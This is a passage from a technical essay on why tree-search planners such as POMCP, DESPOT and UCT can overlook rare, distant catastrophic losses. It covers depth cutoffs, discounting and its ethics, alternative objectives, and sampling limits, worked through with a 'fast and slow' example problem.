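Some software stops much sooner. JuliaPOMDP, a collection of planning packages for the Julia programming language, includes the discount-weight test in its version of POMCPOW, with a default ε of 0.01. The package also has a default maximum depth of 10, and a simulation stops at whichever limit it reaches first. With these defaults, it reaches the maximum depth first unless γ is below about 0.63. At γ = 0.95, the weight after 10 steps is 0.60, and the tail can be as large as 12 Rmax. An older POMCP package from JuliaPOMDP has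 the same two defaults. The documentation on JuliaHub for another version, BasicPOMCP, lists a maximum depth of 20 and no epsilon setting. Users can change all these numbers, but lowering ε alone has no effect if the maximum depth already stops the simulation first.

### Why the discount-weight test is popular

The test takes one line of code and needs only γ, which the designer already has. It does not require knowing the largest possible loss, which the designer can't look up in a black-box simulator. For any γ below 1, the test also guarantees that every simulation ends.

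The epsilon test works well on standard benchmarks because their rewards are similar in size. In the Mars-rover problem, sampling a good rock earns 10 and sampling a bad one loses 10, so a mistake at step 90 changes the return by only 0.1. More generally, the test is harmless if the tail it can cut off is small compared with the usual difference in value between actions, or if the task always ends before the cutoff. A designer who knows the largest loss can check the first condition with one multiplication.

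Some recent planners still leave out reward size. Tran, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT*, study a tree search that merges repeated states to save simulations. One variant sets its depth from the number of simulations n and the discount factor:

H = log n / (2 log(1/γ)), rounded up

This makes the discount weight at the cutoff at most 1/√n, so it is POMCP's test with an ε that shrinks as the number of simulations n grows. With γ = 0.95, 10,000 simulations give a depth of 90, and a million give 135. The search is deep enough to include the loss at step 100 after about 28,500 simulations.

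A growing depth improves on a fixed one because the search will eventually reach any particular loss. But Tran and colleagues bound the cutoff error by γ^H times the largest error in the leaf estimates, and the largest leaf error does depend on reward size. In the fast and slow problem, a leaf estimate of zero can be wrong by 1,000,000 in the state just before the loss. Bringing the bound down to 1 would take a trillion simulations.

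### Sparse sampling and the permitted value error

Kearns and colleagues calculate the depth from the accuracy they want. Their ε is the permitted error in value. From any starting state, an agent that uses the planner at every step must have an expected return within ε of the best possible.

For the cutoff alone, they give a simple formula. The rewards after step H add up to at most ε if

H = log(Rmax/(ε(1 − γ))) / log(1/γ), rounded up

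With Rmax = 1,000,000, γ = 0.95 and a permitted value error of 1, H is 328. The search would reach the fault even with a much looser requirement, since any permitted error below about 118,000 takes it past step 100.

The full theorem requires a deeper search, because the planner also makes sampling errors and its mistakes add up over many decisions. It uses Vmax = Rmax/(1 − γ), the largest possible value, and an internal tolerance λ = ε(1 − γ)²/4. The depth H and the width C, which is the number of samples per action at each node, are then

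H = log(Vmax/λ) / log(1/γ), rounded up

C = (Vmax/λ)² × [2H log(kH Vmax²/λ²) + log(Rmax/λ)]

where k is the number of actions.

The proof bounds the error level by level, from the bottom of the tree to the root. The zeros at the bottom can be wrong by as much as Vmax. Each backup adds a sampling error of at most λ, provided the samples are reasonably representative, and then multiplies the total by γ. At the root, the sampling errors add up to at most λ/(1 − γ), and the error from the cutoff is at most γ^H · Vmax. The formula for H keeps the cutoff error no larger than λ, so each action's estimate is within 2λ/(1 − γ) of its true value.

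The agent can make an error of this size at every step for the rest of its run, which multiplies the error by another factor of 1/(1 − γ). The proof adds an equal amount for the small chance that the samples are badly unrepresentative. The total is 4λ/(1 − γ)², which equals ε.

For the fast and slow problem with a permitted value error of 1, λ is 0.000625 and Vmax is 20 million. The theorem then requires a depth of 472 and a width of about 5 × 10^25. The guarantee is valid, but with two actions the tree would have more than 10^12,000 leaves, too many for any computer to search.

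Most of this computation comes from the width, since a single run of 472 steps takes little compute. Width grows roughly with the square of Rmax, while depth grows only with its logarithm. The theorem holds for any probabilities in the simulator, so the width must allow for rare, enormous losses that a smaller sample would miss. Even if no reward or loss exceeded 1, the theorem would require a depth of 203 and a width of about 10^13.

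Kearns and colleagues suggest a practical alternative to fixing ε in advance. The planner starts with a loose target and tightens it, increasing H and C together, until time runs out. The target it has reached by then may still be too loose to be useful for judging the decision.

### What a value error of 1 allows

With a permitted value error of 1, an agent can choose *fast* and still meet the guarantee even though a loss of a million is possible, because *fast* is worth only 0.92 less than *slow*. The error limit applies to a discounted average, and a large loss that is late and improbable changes that average little.

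In this case, the proof gives a stronger result than the stated guarantee. With the depth and width above, each action's estimate is almost certain to be within 0.025 of its true value, which is accurate enough to distinguish −0.92 from 0. A designer who relied only on the guarantee would need to set the permitted value error below 0.92.

A planner can also apply this kind of limit separately at each node. TrailBlazer, the algorithm in *Blazing the trails before beating the path* (2026), permits an error of ε at the root and larger errors at deeper nodes, because discounting reduces the effect of those errors on the root's value. Once the permitted error at a node exceeds the largest possible value, any estimate is accurate enough and the search goes no deeper. The maximum depth therefore grows with log(1/ε) + log(1/(1 − γ)).

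Rmax does not appear in that expression because the largest possible value is set to 1/(1 − γ), which is equivalent to scaling the largest reward to 1. To apply the formula to a problem whose largest loss is a million, a designer has to divide all the rewards and ε by a million. The designer therefore still has to know the largest loss.

### DESPOT and the gap between bounds

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) describes a planner that stops when it has nearly determined the value at the root. The planner first samples a fixed number of scenarios, 500 in most of the paper's tests. Each scenario has a hidden starting state and a sequence of random numbers, so a given sequence of actions always has the same outcome in that scenario. The planner then grows one tree that covers all the scenarios.

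At every node, DESPOT keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of the best plan. This value is the average return over the sampled scenarios, minus a penalty for large plans, which tend to fit the sample too closely. The lower bound comes from simulating a simple default policy, such as always moving east in the Mars-rover problem. The upper bound can come from an easier version of the problem in which the agent sees the true state, or from Rmax/(1 − γ).

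Each pass through the tree follows the action with the highest upper bound and gives priority to observations whose bounds are still too far apart. It expands the tree along this path and updates the bounds back up to the root. The search ends when the gap between the root's bounds is no larger than a target, ε₀, or when time runs out. Ye and colleagues allowed one second per decision.

If time runs out first, the chosen plan still falls short of the best one by at most the remaining gap, plus any amount by which the initial upper bound was too low, as Ye and colleagues proved. POMCP's discount-weight test provides no such limit.

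Here, the best plan is the best one for the sampled scenarios in a tree of limited height D. At any node deeper than D, DESPOT sets both bounds to the default policy's simulated value, so the gap between them is zero whether or not that value is accurate.

In the fast and slow problem, suppose D is 90 and the default policy's simulations end before step 100. Every scenario, even one that contains the fault, then gives fast a return of exactly 5. The bounds at the root can meet, apart from the penalty for plan size, and DESPOT chooses fast. If it kept true bounds at depth 90, the gap for fast would remain near 198,000, and the search would continue until time ran out. Drawing dangerous scenarios more often, as a later variant of DESPOT does, would not help, because no simulation reaches the loss.

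Ye and colleagues set D to 90 in their tests because γ^D is then about 0.01 at the usual discount factor of 0.95. The limit on the discount weight therefore applies in DESPOT too, however small ε₀ is. Their theorem on DESPOT's true performance, rather than its performance on the sampled scenarios, includes a term of up to γ^D · Rmax/(1 − γ) to account for this, which is the same tail bound as before.

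### Scaling the cutoff to the largest loss

A designer can make POMCP's test depend on reward size without changing its code. For a tail of at most e, the threshold for the discount weight should be

e(1 − γ)/Rmax

In the fast and slow problem, keeping the tail to at most 1 requires a threshold of 5 × 10^−8 instead of 0.01. Each simulation then lasts 328 steps, about 3.6 times as long as before. Simulations of this length would often be practical, but the planner would still need to run enough of them for the fault to appear in some.

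Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, use the same calculation to train value estimates for simulated robots. Many of these simulations stop after a fixed number of steps even though the task could continue, so the recorded returns omit later rewards. The researchers extend each run until the omitted part of the return is at most a tolerance τ, even for the last step before the original limit. They set τ according to the size of each task's returns and assume that no reward exceeds a known rmax. With rmax = 1,000,000, τ = 1 and γ = 0.95, their formula adds 328 steps.

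A stopping rule does not always need a known maximum cost. Zanni, Assaad and Soleymani (2026), in *Age of Information Optimization for Status Updates in Integrated Sensing and Communication*, consider a base station that keeps a remote monitor up to date. The cost at each step has no maximum because it includes the age of the monitor's information, which can grow without limit if updates keep failing. But the age rises by at most 1 per step, and discounting shrinks its weight faster than the age grows.

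Zanni and colleagues use this to decide how many ages their program has to distinguish. If it treats every age above A as equal to A, the total discounted cost changes by at most γ^A/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.95, A has to be at least 59 for an average error of 1 per step and at least 194 for an error of 0.001. They limit the range of states, but a planner could use a known growth rate in the same way to limit search depth.

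Other knowledge about the losses can shorten the search. If the loss of a million can happen only once, the tail is at most γ^D × 1,000,000, and 270 steps bring it below 1.

All these calculations depend on a true limit on the losses or on how fast they can grow. A designer may find one in the simulator's reward code or derive it from the task, for example from the cost of replacing everything the agent could destroy. Capping the losses inside the simulator also creates a limit, but it changes the problem. With a cap of 1,000, the fault would reduce the fast action's expected return by only 0.006, making it the better action.

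It is unsafe to set Rmax to the largest loss seen in a set of trial runs. Suppose the designer runs fast 300 times and, as is likely, the fault never occurs. The largest recorded reward, in absolute value, is then 5. With Rmax = 5, γ = 0.95 and a permitted tail of 1, the formula gives a search depth of 90, the same as POMCP's test with ε = 0.01.

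## Discounting and distant losses

A planner that simulates 328 steps, and runs enough simulations to encounter the fault, will choose slow in the fast and slow problem. If the loss at step 100 were 100,000 instead of 1,000,000, discounting it at γ = 0.95 and weighting it by its probability of 1 in 1,000 would reduce the value of fast by only 0.59, from 5 to 4.41. The planner would then choose fast, and so would a planner with a complete table of probabilities and unlimited computing time.

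The search has left nothing out here, so someone who still thinks "fast" is the wrong choice has to change the objective, either by discounting less or by giving bad outcomes more weight than a plain average does. A designer can often find out by experiment whether the search or the objective is the problem. If a longer search or a larger sample changes the choice, the problem is the search, but if only a higher discount factor γ changes it, the problem is the objective.

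### The break-even loss

Suppose an action brings an immediate gain b and, with probability p, a loss after T steps. The action is worth taking, by the discounted average, as long as the loss is smaller than

b/(p·γ^T)

For fast, b is 5 and p is 0.001. At step 100 the break-even loss is about 844,500, so the planner refuses to risk losing a million but will risk losing 100,000. If the loss came at step 200, the break-even loss would be about 143 million. Without discounting, it would be 5,000 at any delay.

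Each extra step raises the break-even loss by about 5.3%, and each extra hundred steps multiply it by 169. A penalty that deters the planner at step 100 can therefore be far too small at step 200, so increasing the penalty is unreliable unless the designer knows roughly when the loss would occur. Raising γ is more effective, since at γ = 0.99 the break-even loss is about 13,700 at step 100 and 37,300 at step 200.

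Some losses grow while the agent puts off dealing with them. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) conclude that a discounting agent should postpone such a loss for as long as it grows more slowly than discounting shrinks it. At γ = 0.95, that means any growth below 5.3% per step. Suppose some damage costs 1,000 to repair today and the cost rises by 4% per step. By step 100 the repair costs about 50,500, but discounted to today that is only 299, so the agent waits. The same comparison holds at every later step, so the agent never makes the repair. Tannira and Bettencourt call this course "ruinous" and compare it to runaway debt.

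### What the discount factor stands for

Whether neglecting a distant catastrophe is a mistake depends on why the discount factor γ is below 1. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists several reasons for discounting in *reinforcement learning*, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards: the agent's time preferences, an unknown end to the task, and more stable learning.

If γ expresses a real preference for earlier rewards, neglecting distant losses follows from the agent's aims. At γ = 0.95, the system's owner would have to regard a loss of 1 now as equivalent to a loss of 169 at step 100. People may feel that way about small sums of money, but it is harder to believe that they feel that way about a death. Experiments also find that people often discount losses less steeply than gains. Tannira and Bettencourt explain this by dread, which they model as a penalty for every moment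 spent waiting. In one of their examples, mild dread makes the total burden of a distant loss level off at half the loss's size instead of shrinking to nothing. If a risk caused dread in proportion to its probability, the loss of 100,000 would then count for about 50 in expectation, and slow would clearly be the better choice. Even an impatient owner might therefore not want to apply the same γ to all gains and losses.

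Under the survival reading, which Kaelbling and colleagues pointed out, a loss at step 100 counts for little because there is only a 0.6% chance that the process lasts that long. Neglecting the loss is correct if this is true, but it may not be:

- The chance of ending has to be realistic. With γ = 0.95, a run lasts 20 steps on average, so the figure is wrong for a machine that normally runs for thousands. Tannira and Bettencourt note that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those measured in people and animals.
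- The ending must not depend on what the agent does. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this explicit by defining a random stopping time that is independent of the agent's path.
- The loss has to end with the process. If a robot starts a slow gas leak and its owner scraps it at step 60, the robot earns no more rewards, but the leak continues.

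The survival reading can also make an agent that is certain to die look safe. *Stochastic Decision Horizons* considers a process that is certain to survive until some step and certain to be dead from then on. If that step is 90 and γ is 0.95, the discounted chance of survival is 99%.

Often γ is just a mathematical convenience. It keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, makes each update shrink the differences between candidate value functions until they converge. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, observe that some applications treat γ as an artificial parameter that helps the algorithm. PocMan seems to be one, because Silver and Veness planned with γ = 0.95 but reported undiscounted scores. When γ is only a convenience, discounting away a distant catastrophe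 is an unintended effect of the model, since nobody decided that the loss was unimportant. In a task that ends, such as the fast and slow problem, the sum would be finite without discounting.

### The dispute over pure time preference

Economists and philosophers have argued for a century about whether a harm can matter less only because it happens later. They call discounting harm for this reason pure time preference, and they usually debate it in relation to future generations.

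The economist Frank Ramsey called the discounting of future enjoyments "ethically indefensible". In a 2018 working paper, Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern contrast this view with an argument by the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who showed that no satisfactory ranking of possible futures treats every generation equally if the future is endless and the range of futures is wide enough. Kenneth Arrow, another economist, accepted the argument, apparently with reluctance. Koopmans also gave the standard derivation of exponential discounting. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* presents this derivation as resting on two assumptions: that preferences depend on relative delays, not calendar dates, and that people prefer earlier rewards to equal later ones. The derivation yields a single discount factor between 0 and 1, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts the second assumption.

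Koopmans's objection to treating all generations equally depends on an endless future. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern avoid it by including the risk of extinction, which can make expected total welfare finite without pure time preference. A distant disaster is then discounted only for the chance that nobody will be alive to suffer it.

The philosopher Derek Parfit made the best-known attack on discounting for time in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983). His central example is death from escaped radiation. At 5% a year, he wrote, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. (With ordinary compounding the figure is about 285 million, and it takes roughly another 25 years to reach a billion.) Parfit accepted that deaths in 400 years are less likely if someone may have found a remedy by then. He saw this as a reason to give the prediction a lower probability,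 but not to care less about the deaths if they do occur. He added that predictions don't become less reliable at a fixed percentage per year, so a time discount represents uncertainty poorly.

The same distinction applies to planning. The fault in the fast and slow problem already has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If the designer chose γ = 0.95 because distant events might not happen, the planner discounts the fault for uncertainty twice, once through its probability and again through γ.

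Parfit also considered several other defences of discounting. One is that later harm is cheaper to compensate, because money set aside now will grow. He replied that this is irrelevant if nobody will pay compensation, for example because the victims can't be identified. Another is that without discounting, the present generation would have to make unlimited sacrifices. But a discount rate can favour preventing a minor catastrophe soon over a major one much later, even when preventing either would require the same sacrifice.

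The most lasting defence of discounting appeals to special relationships. Parents may care more about their children than about strangers, so perhaps a generation may favour its near descendants. Parfit thought this might justify some discounting, but only down to a certain level, and not for grave harms. For example, if a government expects fallout from a nuclear test to kill several people, it shouldn't move the test to the Indian Ocean so that the victims will be foreigners.

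Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, revives the argument from special relationships and answers both of these objections. Delta is the rate of pure time preference. Mogensen grants that moral philosophers broadly agree the rate should be zero, but suggests they may have overlooked reasons of this kind. Even if Mogensen is right, an argument based on ties between people does not support a discount of 5% per simulation step, where a step may last a second and the same people are alive at both ends of the run.

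### Never reaching the goal

Discounting can keep an agent from reaching its goal even when the environment is deterministic and the search is perfect. In *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) prove that if an agent can reach its goal at finite cost but can also go round in a cycle, there are step costs and a discount factor for which the best discounted policy never reaches the goal.

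Their example has six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. The agent starts at 0 and moves one position left or right each step, except that a move left from 0 leaves it where it is. The penalty for a move is 1 from position 0, 2 from position 1, and so on up to 5 from position 4. Going straight to the goal incurs a total penalty of 15 and none after that. Staying at 0 incurs a penalty of 1 per step forever.

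With a discount factor of 0.9, the endless payments add up to 10, while the trip to the goal costs 11.4, so the agent stays put. The same happens for any discount factor below about 0.916. The usual 0.95 would be high enough here, but it fails on a slightly harder task in which a leak costs 1 per step and a one-time repair costs 21. At γ = 0.95, the discounted cost of an endless leak is only 20, so the planner never makes the repair, although the undiscounted cost of the leak would exceed that of the repair after 21 steps.

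Where success is uncertain, discounting can also favour speed over safety. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that with a lower γ, the optimal policy may give up some chance of success to finish sooner. Suppose one route reaches the goal in 20 steps with probability 99%, another takes 10 steps with probability 90%, and the goal is worth 1. At γ = 0.95 the routes are worth 0.35 and 0.54, so the planner picks the shorter route, even though it fails ten times as often.

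Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that a carefully chosen discount factor could avoid the trap, but they consider this an unreliable heuristic. They prefer to add up undiscounted physical costs, such as time or energy, until the agent reaches the goal and stops.

### Objectives without a fixed discount

The simplest alternative is to add up rewards without discounting. In the fast and slow problem with a loss of 100,000, the expected total for fast is 5 − 100 = −95, so the planner chooses slow. However, the task has to end, or the totals may be infinite. The tail bound also fails at γ = 1, so a search that stops early has no guarantee unless the designer can bound the remaining losses in some other way.

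For tasks that never end, a planner can maximize the average reward per step over an unlimited run, which gives late steps the same weight as early ones. But, as Grand-Clément and Petrik note, rewards gathered in finite time don't affect this average. A single loss of 100,000, or of 100 billion, disappears when spread over infinitely many steps, so fast and slow both average 0 and rank equally. A small permanent loss does affect the average: if the fault instead caused a loss of 1 at every step from step 100 onwards, fast would average −0.001 and slow would score higher.

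Optimizing the average also has practical drawbacks. The average can jump after a tiny change in policy, and many algorithms rely on assumptions about how the states connect. Grand-Clément and Petrik warn that these assumptions may be hard to check when only samples are available, as with a black-box simulator. Georgiev and colleagues add that an agent may circle forever in a region where steps carry almost no penalty and never reach its goal. A bonus for reaching the goal can prevent this if the designer sets its size correctly.

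Blackwell optimality, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962, removes the need to choose a particular γ. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted value for every γ close enough to 1. With a loss of 100,000, fast is worth 5 − 100γ^100, which is negative for every γ above about 0.9705, so slow is Blackwell optimal. A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best average reward. Losses that happen only once can affect which policy is Blackwell optimal, but they don't change the average reward.

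| Objective (loss of 100,000 at step 100) | Value of fast | Value of slow | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted, γ = 0.95 | 4.41 | 0 | Fast |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | −31.6 | 0 | Slow |
| Total reward | −95 | 0 | Slow |
| Average reward per step | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Blackwell | Below 0 for every γ above 0.9705 | 0 | Slow |

Blackwell optimality still uses expected values. If the loss were 4,000, the expected loss would be at most 4, and fast would be Blackwell optimal despite the risk.

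It is hard to know how close to 1 γ must be. If the loss of 100,000 came at step 200, γ would have to exceed 0.985 instead of 0.9705. Raising γ a little may not help. In an example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, one action gives an immediate reward of 1, while another gives 0, then 6, then −8. The second is worth 6γ − 8γ², which is more than 1 only when γ is between 1/4 and 1/2. Below that range, the 6 is discounted too heavily to justify the second action. Within it, the 6 still counts for enough, while the later loss is discounted more heavily. Above it, the loss counts for enough to make the first action better. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that the best choice between two policies can switch back and forth any number of times as γ rises.

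For problems with finitely many states and actions, Grand-Clément and Petrik proved that there is a threshold for the discount factor γ above which every discounted-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. They also gave a formula for a safe value of γ, but it is extremely conservative. For a problem with ten states, probabilities in multiples of 0.001 and rewards of up to 100,000, the formula gives a γ within about 10^−1446 of 1.

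Later work has tightened the formula, most recently *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026). But some problems need a γ extremely close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues cite cases with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) has to be on the order of 2^(n/3), or about a million for 60 states. At that γ, POMCP's discount-weight test with ε = 0.01 would let each simulation run for more than four million steps.

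A designer also cannot rely on setting γ to 0.999999999. According to Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, a computer with limited numerical precision may then find only a policy that maximizes average reward, or one that meets a slightly more selective criterion. In the worst case, rounding erases the one-off losses that Blackwell optimality should count.

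### Shorter horizons and inaccurate models

There is a good argument for using a low γ even when the designer cares about the distant future. If the model is wrong, its long-range predictions may be mostly error, and a planner that relies on them can do worse than one that ignores them.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, worked this out by using two discount factors. One defines how well the agent has done and is part of the problem. The other is a setting of the planner, which the designer may lower. Their bound on the resulting loss has two parts. Writing γ_eval for the discount factor that defines success and γ for the planner's, the first is

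(γ_eval − γ) · Rmax/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ))

The first part of the loss comes from planning with a discount factor γ lower than γ_eval, the one used for evaluation, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second part comes from estimating the model from limited data. It grows with γ, because a more far-sighted planner has more candidate policies to choose from and so more ways to fit the noise, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Some γ in between should therefore work best.

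To test this, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions, and set γ_eval to 0.99. The planner had to model each problem from 5 to 50 short runs. The best planning γ averaged only about 0.4 to 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. UCT showed a similar pattern on the Mars-rover problem, where the simulator was accurate but the number of simulations was limited. Episodes lasted hundreds of steps, but an intermediate search depth of well under 20 steps scored highest. The best depth increased as the budget grew from 5,000 to 100,000 simulations.

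Recent planners with learned models show a similar trade-off. In *HaM-World* (2026), the best planning horizon ranged from 6 to 14 steps across four control tasks. At 20 steps, returns on three of the tasks were 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's default of 6.

Poor results at long range don't always come from the model. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) describes a planner whose success rate fell from 94% to 26% when the goal was 100 steps away instead of 25. With a different objective, based on a learned estimate of how reachable the goal was, the planner succeeded 98% of the time at both distances. With a less accurate model, however, it succeeded only 34% of the time using this objective, compared with 70% using a simpler objective.

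None of these experiments includes a rare catastrophe. Jiang and colleagues drew average rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, so no state was far worse than the rest. Their theorems also assume that rewards are never negative, but this matters less, since adding a constant to every reward in an endless discounted problem leaves the best policy unchanged. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) also supports shorter horizons, especially when the agent can't see the full state. Its bound is tightest when actions have little influence on the next state and all states have similar values. Neither condition holds when a choice can't be undone and may lead to a huge loss.

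*Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) explains that planning with a lower γ leads to the same policy as keeping the original γ but assuming that, with some fixed probability at each step, the next state does not depend on the current state or action. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 makes that probability about 4%. Over 100 steps, the planner in effect assumes that the first action still matters in only 1.6% of runs, which removes real long-range effects along with false ones.

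Rathnam and colleagues also show that the correction is strongest for actions with plenty of data and weakest for those with little, the reverse of what one would want, so it works poorly when the data are uneven. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise found that the benefit depends heavily on how evenly the data cover the states.

In the fast and slow problem, suppose the loss is 100,000, success is defined by γ = 0.99, and the designer plans with γ = 0.95 because the simulator may be inaccurate. Fast is then valued at 4.41, but its value at γ = 0.99 is −31.6. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the planning γ by cross-validation, which means planning with one part of the data and scoring the result on the rest with the γ that defines success. In their tests, this did nearly as well as the best fixed γ for each amount of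 data. With only a few hundred runs of fast, however, the fault would probably appear in neither part, and the scores would not reveal the problem with using 0.95.

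## Rare losses that sampling misses

Suppose the search now runs past step 100, so that any simulation with a fault includes the loss of a million. An exact calculation would give fast a value of −0.92, making slow the better choice. A planner that relies on simulations may still choose fast, because only one in 1,000 simulations of fast contains the fault.

### How many simulations are enough

An event with probability p fails to appear in n independent simulations with probability (1 − p)^n. For 1,000 simulations of fast, this is 0.999^1000, or 0.37. In more than a third of searches, then, every run of fast returns 5. Reducing the chance of a complete miss to 5% takes about 3,000 runs. (In reverse, the same formula limits how large an unknown p can plausibly be after a series of runs without a failure.)

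The estimated loss can still be far off when the sample includes a fault. The loss term of fast is −5,920 with probability 0.001 and 0 otherwise, so its standard deviation is 5,920 × √(0.001 × 0.999), or 187. The standard error of an average over n runs is 187/√n, which after 1,000 runs is 5.9, as large as the expected loss.

The next table gives the chance that a planner wrongly chooses fast because fast's average over n runs is above 0, the value of slow.

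| Simulations of fast | Standard error | Chance of no fault in any run | Chance of choosing fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10.8 | 74% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 37% | 37% |
| 1,200 | 5.4 | 30% | 66% |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 0.005% | 33% |
| 100,000 | 0.59 | Practically zero | 6% |

The error rate rises between 1,000 and 1,200 runs. With 1,000 runs, a single fault lowers the average by 5.92, which makes it negative, so the planner chooses slow. With 1,200 runs, a single fault lowers it by only 4.93, so the planner has to draw two faults to choose slow. Even with 10,000 runs, which almost always include several faults, the planner chooses the wrong action a third of the time because the two actions differ by only 0.92.

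A rarer fault needs more runs even if the expected loss stays the same. With a probability of 1 in a million and a loss of a billion, fast would still be worth −0.92, but the planner would need 1,000 times as many runs for the same reliability. *Safe Start* (2026), a paper on decisions under extreme risk, accepts an estimate of a rare probability p only if its error is small relative to p. An estimate of zero fails that standard however small p is. Achieving a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100/p runs, or 100,000 for the original fault, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000.

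Having more actions to choose from makes a mistake more likely. Suppose the agent can choose slow or any of ten versions of fast, each with an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a fault. After 1,000 runs of each version, there is a 99% chance that at least one version will have shown no fault. The planner will choose a version with no observed faults, because its average is exactly 5.

### Where the samples run out

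POMCP's hundreds of thousands of simulations a second would be enough for a single choice between fast and slow, but a tree search has to divide its simulations again at every step. If a planner spreads 10,000 runs evenly over three actions per step, each sequence of five actions gets about 41. A 1-in-1,000 fault that can start after the fifth action has a 96% chance of appearing in none of those 41 runs. UCT spreads its runs less evenly, so branches with poor early averages get fewer. For sparse sampling, the suggested way to save computation is to multiply the number of samples per action by γ² at each level. If γ is 0.95, this leaves less than 5% of the root's number at level 30.

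Once a simulation leaves the tree, the rollout policy determines which losses can appear and how often. If a loss requires ten particular moves in a row, with four moves available each time, it occurs in about one random rollout in a million, even if a competent player would make those moves every time.

Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) examined this effect in chess in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*. They took a typical position from a grandmaster game and compared several rankings of the available moves with the ranking from an 8-ply search. The ranking from random rollouts matched it only loosely and placed some very poor moves high. The ranking from rollouts between two players that each searched 2 plies matched it closely. In another position, these 2-ply rollouts revealed a trap 9 plies deep that a direct 2-ply search had missed. Better rollouts can therefore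 reveal losses that the tree doesn't reach, but each one takes more computation.

Hidden states are another source of missed losses. POMCP starts each simulation from a particle, one of its stored guesses at the true state. If the dangerous state has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the planner draws 1,000 particles, there is a 37% chance that none of them represents it. More simulations from the same particles would not help. (A learned model that predicts only one average future can lose the rare outcome before any sampling begins.)

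In tests of POMCP for *Missingness-MDPs* (2026), the agent's belief sometimes collapsed after an observation that the planner had not encountered. To keep POMCP competitive, the researchers then gave it the true belief, which a real-world agent would not have. The tests used 1,000 simulations per decision, random rollouts and a maximum depth of 20.

### When early rewards mislead UCT

Kocsis and Szepesvári's guarantee that UCT eventually finds the best action doesn't limit how long this takes. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed a simple problem that takes UCT extremely long to solve. The agent can stop or continue at each of D steps. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, stopping at the second gives 1 − 2/D, and the reward keeps falling by 1/D per step, down to 0 at the last. Continuing to the end gives 1, the highest reward.

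Each step towards the best result therefore offers a worse reward for exiting than the one before. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves UCT's choices unchanged and turns the example into a safety problem, in which the only path without a loss passes exits with larger and larger losses. UCT tries the early exits, finds them better than the later ones, and returns to the long path more and more rarely.

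*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in the original proof. By its formula, the minimum number of simulations before UCT first reaches the end of a 32-step chain is a tower of 14 nested exponentials, the second of which already exceeds e^(10^24). A variant with a larger exploration bonus still needs at least 2^1024 simulations, or about 10^308. The paper gives this figure for a chain of 25 steps, but its formula produces it at 32. Breadth-first search of the full binary tree for 32 steps would take about 4 billion steps. Orseau and Munos also proved a similar result for the selection rule in AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, assuming that its network rates both actions equally.

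These are worst cases, but milder versions also slow UCT down. Ramanujan and colleagues built two-player game trees, 20 levels deep, with two possible first moves. One led to a forced win but had average results in random play, while the other had better results but allowed the opponent to force a win. In trees where the agent's winning strategy was near the top and the opponent's was deep down, UCT settled on the right move after 560 simulations on average if its first samples favoured that move. It took 3,800 if they favoured the wrong one.

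Part of the delay arises because UCT uses plain averages. If a position averages 0 after 1,000 visits and every later visit returns 1, the average takes another 2,333 visits to reach 0.7. The search may have found the right continuation long before the value near the root reflects it.

Coquelin and Munos proposed a safer version of UCT, with a bonus that grows exponentially with the depth remaining below a node. Its worst case is much better, but it samples almost uniformly for a long time, even on easy problems. *Blazing the trails before beating the path* describes uniform sparse sampling as the safe choice for the same reason, although it can't exploit a favourable problem as UCT can. POMCP uses the same bonus as UCT, and Maisto, Gregoretti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Active Inference Tree Search in Large POMDPs* that it also has a difficult worst case.

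### Choosing the exploration constant

UCT's exploration constant c has to suit the range of the rewards, and a rare catastrophe makes that range enormous. If the designer sets c for ordinary rewards, one catastrophic sample can stop UCT from exploring an action. Suppose fast had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fault, which would make it worth 4.41 and the right choice. UCT would still have a 9.5% chance of drawing a fault within its first 1,000 runs of fast. After drawing one, UCT with c = 5 would switch to slow and not try fast again for more than 10^14 simulations.

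Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events*, first studied this problem in a bandit, a repeated choice between slot machines called "arms". The first arm usually gives a reward of about −30 and the second about −70. In the hard setting, each play of either arm has a 10% chance of giving −1,000 instead. The first arm is still better, with an average of −127 against −163.

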